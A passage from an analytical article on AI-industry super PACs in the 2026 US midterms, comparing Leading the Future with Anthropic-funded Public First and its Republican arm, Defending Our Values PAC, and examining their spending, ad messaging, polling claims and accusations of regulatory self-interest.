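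Leading the Future had also spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary in North Carolina's 1st district. Buckhout then lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, after a separate pro-regulation group, the Guardrails Alliance, spent $612,000 against her. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First's network spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th district, and the Democrat Manny Rutinel unseated him. Defending Our Values PAC reported no spending on Evans.

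But if losing Republican candidates is a crushing blow, Public First suffered one too. Its Republican arm had spent $4.2 million on nominees who lost, close to what Leading the Future's side spent on Graham. White's tally of twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election makes the PAC's record look better than it was, because it includes Marques's defeat in Alabama but leaves out those of De La Cruz, Mealer and Singer.

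There is also little sign that the two Republican arms opposed each other directly. American Mission had stayed out of the two Texas races when the PAC first entered them, and Leading the Future's reported spending in Utah was in a different district and in another party's primary. So neither group's candidates beat the other's, and both groups had candidates who lost to Democrats.

AI may have hurt Graham in particular. Andrews called her "Data Center Darline", and on the day of the election voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But opposing a local data centre is different from supporting safety rules for AI developers, and the PAC was neutral on data centres.

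Leading the Future also had a large group of winners. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED's reporting, which Stan cites. Those wins are weak evidence that its ads worked, as Maloy's win is for Defending Our Values PAC's ads, but the winners will still vote on AI bills. The results did damage the idea that industry money can win a hard race for a Republican. But "crushing" is too strong, because the network finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, about two and a half times what the PAC spent on all its races.

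## What it told Republican voters

Defending Our Values PAC said it chose candidates for their views on AI, but the ads reporters have described mostly presented those candidates as allies of Trump.

### The policies

When it announced its first gift, Anthropic listed four priorities shared by the politicians Public First Action would work with:

- Companies building the most powerful models should show the public how they manage the risks.
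- Congress should not override state AI laws unless it passes stronger safeguards of its own.
- The United States should control exports of AI chips to stay ahead of "authoritarian adversaries".
- Targeted rules should deal with AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, which Anthropic considers the nearest-term high risks.

Public First Action's website goes further on transparency, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), calling for legal protection for whistleblowers who "expose dangerous activity by AI companies" and for developers of advanced AI to tell lawmakers and other authorities about their work in advance. In February the group announced a questionnaire for candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* reported that the questionnaire also covers child protection, effects on jobs, and how to divide AI policy between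 Washington and the states.

The group applied the second priority loosely from the start. One of its first ads, in Tennessee, supported two bills from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The TRUMP America AI Act would enact the national framework that Trump had called for in his executive order against state AI laws. Supporting such a bill is consistent with opposing preemption only if the bill's safeguards are stronger than the state laws it displaces.

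### The version for conservatives

Defending Our Values PAC has offered little public explanation of its own. The registration form it filed in August 2026 lists two email addresses and no web page. Its pitch to conservatives comes mainly from Stewart and from an unnamed person who described its plans to Fox News.

Stewart told Deseret News (2026) that the idea grew out of work on the House Intelligence Committee, which helped approve Project Maven, the program that brought AI into military intelligence. That work convinced Stewart that the US had to beat China and that the technology was risky. Stewart's three concerns were "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". Stewart was "disappointed" that the White House had blocked state rules, but praised it for more recently requesting early access to new models so the government could test them.

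In June, Axios quoted Stewart on protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from China. In July, Stewart said that the people running AI companies had spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail was an attack on innovation, and added that "Republicans know better". Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had given $1 million to the network's bipartisan super PAC.

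The Fox News story, which KOTA reprinted, put the same themes in more partisan terms. The PAC argued that conservatives, not Silicon Valley executives, should shape AI policy, and it saw supporting its two new candidates as a way to protect the Republican majority in the House. The network as a whole was unlikely to share that goal, because its Democratic arm was supporting Democrats for the House.

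Export controls were the easiest priority to present to Republican voters, because keeping chips from China is already a conservative cause. "Taking on Big Tech" can cover both transparency rules and the defence of state laws. Child safety was not among Anthropic's four priorities, though Anthropic mentioned it elsewhere in the same announcement. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were almost absent from the messaging. Stewart came closest to mentioning them in the Deseret News interview when he said testing would reveal what "potential threats" a model posed. This is a large omission for a network whose known donors include AI safety researchers, but the network does want the policies Stewart described.

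### What the ads said

In one of its Utah ads, the PAC told voters, "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down,'" Wieder reported in the Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'*. The PAC gave the newspaper a very different reason for supporting Maloy, calling her "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation and saying she had shown leadership among Republicans in Congress.

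Koltai, writing for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, found the same pattern in Texas. The PAC's ad for Carlos De La Cruz appeared to support Trump. An ad from Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, appeared to criticize him and promoted Colin Allred, a former Dallas congressman. Neither ad mentioned AI, and most of the money behind both came from the same nonprofit.

The PAC's February ads for Pete Ricketts may have been closer to its platform. Axios linked them to the senator's efforts to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries. But of the platform's proposals, chip controls would require the least of American AI developers, who would not have to disclose anything under them.

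The network was willing to advertise on AI when it had the right candidate. In the New York primary, its Democratic arm ran an ad saying that Alex Bores "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote a law to hold big tech accountable. Leading the Future's side attacked Bores over support from the convicted crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried. In one ad, it asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Both networks apparently thought that Manhattan Democrats wanted AI to be made safe. Defending Our Values PAC had no Republican candidate with a comparable law to advertise.

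### Do the ads mislead voters?

In *AI Is the New AIPAC*, Usamah Andrabi (2026) of Justice Democrats, a group that backs left-wing candidates, accuses AI super PACs of hiding behind opaque names and "flooding the airwaves with ads that don't mention AI at all". The main example is a Democratic primary in North Carolina, where Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $1.6 million in the final week supporting Representative Valerie Foushee. The PAC's ads presented Foushee as a fighter against Trump and immigration raids. They did not mention that Foushee opposed a federal ban on new data centres while the challenger, Nida Allam, wanted one.

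Justice Democrats had backed Allam, so Andrabi is not neutral, but the example is good. Voters in that race had a real choice on an AI issue, and an AI-focused group spent heavily without telling them about that choice. The complaint is weaker in Utah, where Maloy and the challenger, Phil Lyman, had both called for more openness about a disputed data centre. Lyman also told Wieder, "I think the future is bright with AI."

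In reply, the network can point to its screening, which included Maloy's interview and a questionnaire for other candidates. A defender could add that an ad about Trump's endorsement is true, and that campaigns always advertise what voters care about most. But Public First Action told Axios that it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic rather than an afterthought, and its Republican arm was unlikely to do that with ads that left AI out.

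Leading the Future does the same thing. Its Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing an ad that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative", according to The Texas Tribune. The ad's closest reference to AI was a mention of technology investment that would "defeat China". Another of its ads promised that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation". A Republican who saw the Gober and Maloy ads could not have told from them which network wants more regulation.

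Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) reported that the rival networks were backing the same candidates in a handful of smaller races, including in Oklahoma and New Jersey. The Oklahoma candidate may have been Kevin Hern, whom Defending Our Values PAC supported and Citation Needed lists as a Senate candidate there. If so, voters could learn little from the PAC's support about where Hern stood on AI.

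### What Republicans think about AI rules

Stewart calls AI regulation "an 80/20 issue". According to Deseret News, the network relies on surveys in which 80% of voters want government guardrails on AI development even if they slow it down. If that many voters agree, it seems odd that the ads leave the subject out.

OnMessage Public Strategies found similar results in a poll for Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative coalition. According to The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, 83% of voters in the poll were concerned about AI development and 81% supported guardrails to protect consumers and children. The coalition's policy council includes people from the Family Policy Alliance and the Institute for Family Studies, so others besides Stewart were making a pro-family case for AI rules.

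Both figures cover voters of all parties, but they still give some information about Republicans. Suppose that 45 of every 100 people polled were Republicans. In the coalition's poll, 19 of the 100 did not support guardrails. Even if all 19 were Republicans, 26 of the 45 Republicans, or 58%, would have supported them. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 19 must have been Democrats or independents.

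But that majority came from a question that was very easy to agree with. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose protecting children, and the coalition wanted a high number. The surveys Stewart relies on are better evidence because they mention a tradeoff. None of these figures shows how many Republicans would choose a candidate based on AI, or would still want state rules after hearing that Trump opposed them.

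I suspect that this explains the ads better than any fear of the subject does.

A Republican may favour AI guardrails and still vote based on Trump's endorsement, in which case an ad about the endorsement wins more votes than one about guardrails. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by mid-July no candidates were clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### Whose $15 million was it?

On 17 July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives. Three days later, Fox News credited the project to Defending Our Values PAC and called Rhett Marques and Scott Singer its first beneficiaries.

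The project belonged to the nonprofit Public First Action. Axios, which received the announcement first, and the Washington Examiner both attributed it to the group. The opening ads featured Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, none of whom is among the ten candidates in the PAC's filings. Hawley was not up for election in 2026. Fox's source may have meant that the PAC's new races were part of the larger project, which would fit the timing.

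The nonprofit's plan followed the network's platform more closely than the PAC's ads did. The nonprofit promised ads for a dozen Republicans who had backed bills to tighten control over semiconductors and sensitive technology, and for members who had worked to keep preemption out of the annual defence bill. Some of the money would pay for polling conservatives on their attitudes to AI.

Only a small part of the $15 million pledge can have gone through the PAC by the end of September. The PAC had about $315,000 at the end of June, raised at most $3.1 million over the next three months, and had $632,871 left on 30 September. It therefore spent no more than about $2.8 million in that period, less than a fifth of the pledge. Nearly all of that was the $2.56 million it spent supporting Marques and Singer and opposing Daniel Franzese, a candidate in Singer's Florida race, according to Citation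 Needed.

The person who spoke to Fox said the spending would also raise the two candidates' name recognition for November, but most of it went into their August primaries. Other AI groups also pulled back. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

Public First Action may still have kept its promise. It could have spent the other $12 million or so on issue ads and polling, which do not appear in the PAC's filings. Outsiders cannot yet check whether the project reached $15 million, though Public First Action's annual tax return may eventually give a total.

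### Would the rules favour Anthropic?

Lyman used the PAC's support to accuse Maloy of helping Anthropic influence its own regulation, according to Deseret News. Lyman also suspected that Stewart was protecting a former employee. "It makes you wonder if he's still really controlling that seat," Lyman told Wieder.

Critics outside the Republican Party object more broadly to AI companies' political influence. Campaign Legal Center, which counts Anthropic among the AI companies buying influence, writes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". Andrabi says AI lobbies aim "to protect their own bottom lines". Critics within the industry argue that safety rules protect large companies because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.

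Anthropic replied in its February announcement that good AI rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers and said transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

The exemption answers the concern about small companies well, but the reply about scrutiny does not settle the matter. A rule can burden a company and still help it if it burdens competitors more. Suppose a law requires safety tests that cost $10 million a year. A company that already runs them pays nothing extra, while a rival that doesn't must spend another $10 million. Both face more scrutiny, but the first gains an advantage.

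How far this applies to Anthropic depends on the policy. In July, Anthropic called for limits on chip exports and on "distillation attacks" (training a competing model on another model's outputs). It has an obvious commercial interest in both limits, since they would hold back Chinese competitors. They would also help OpenAI and Google. In the same announcement, Anthropic asked for the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. It is harder to see a commercial motive for that request, because Anthropic develops some of the most powerful models and would be among the first companies affected.

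The charge is even weaker against the PAC. Anthropic's gifts could not pay for the PAC's election work. Candidates such as Alex Mealer, who wanted uniform national rules, were also a poor choice for anyone trying to buy the laws Anthropic preferred.
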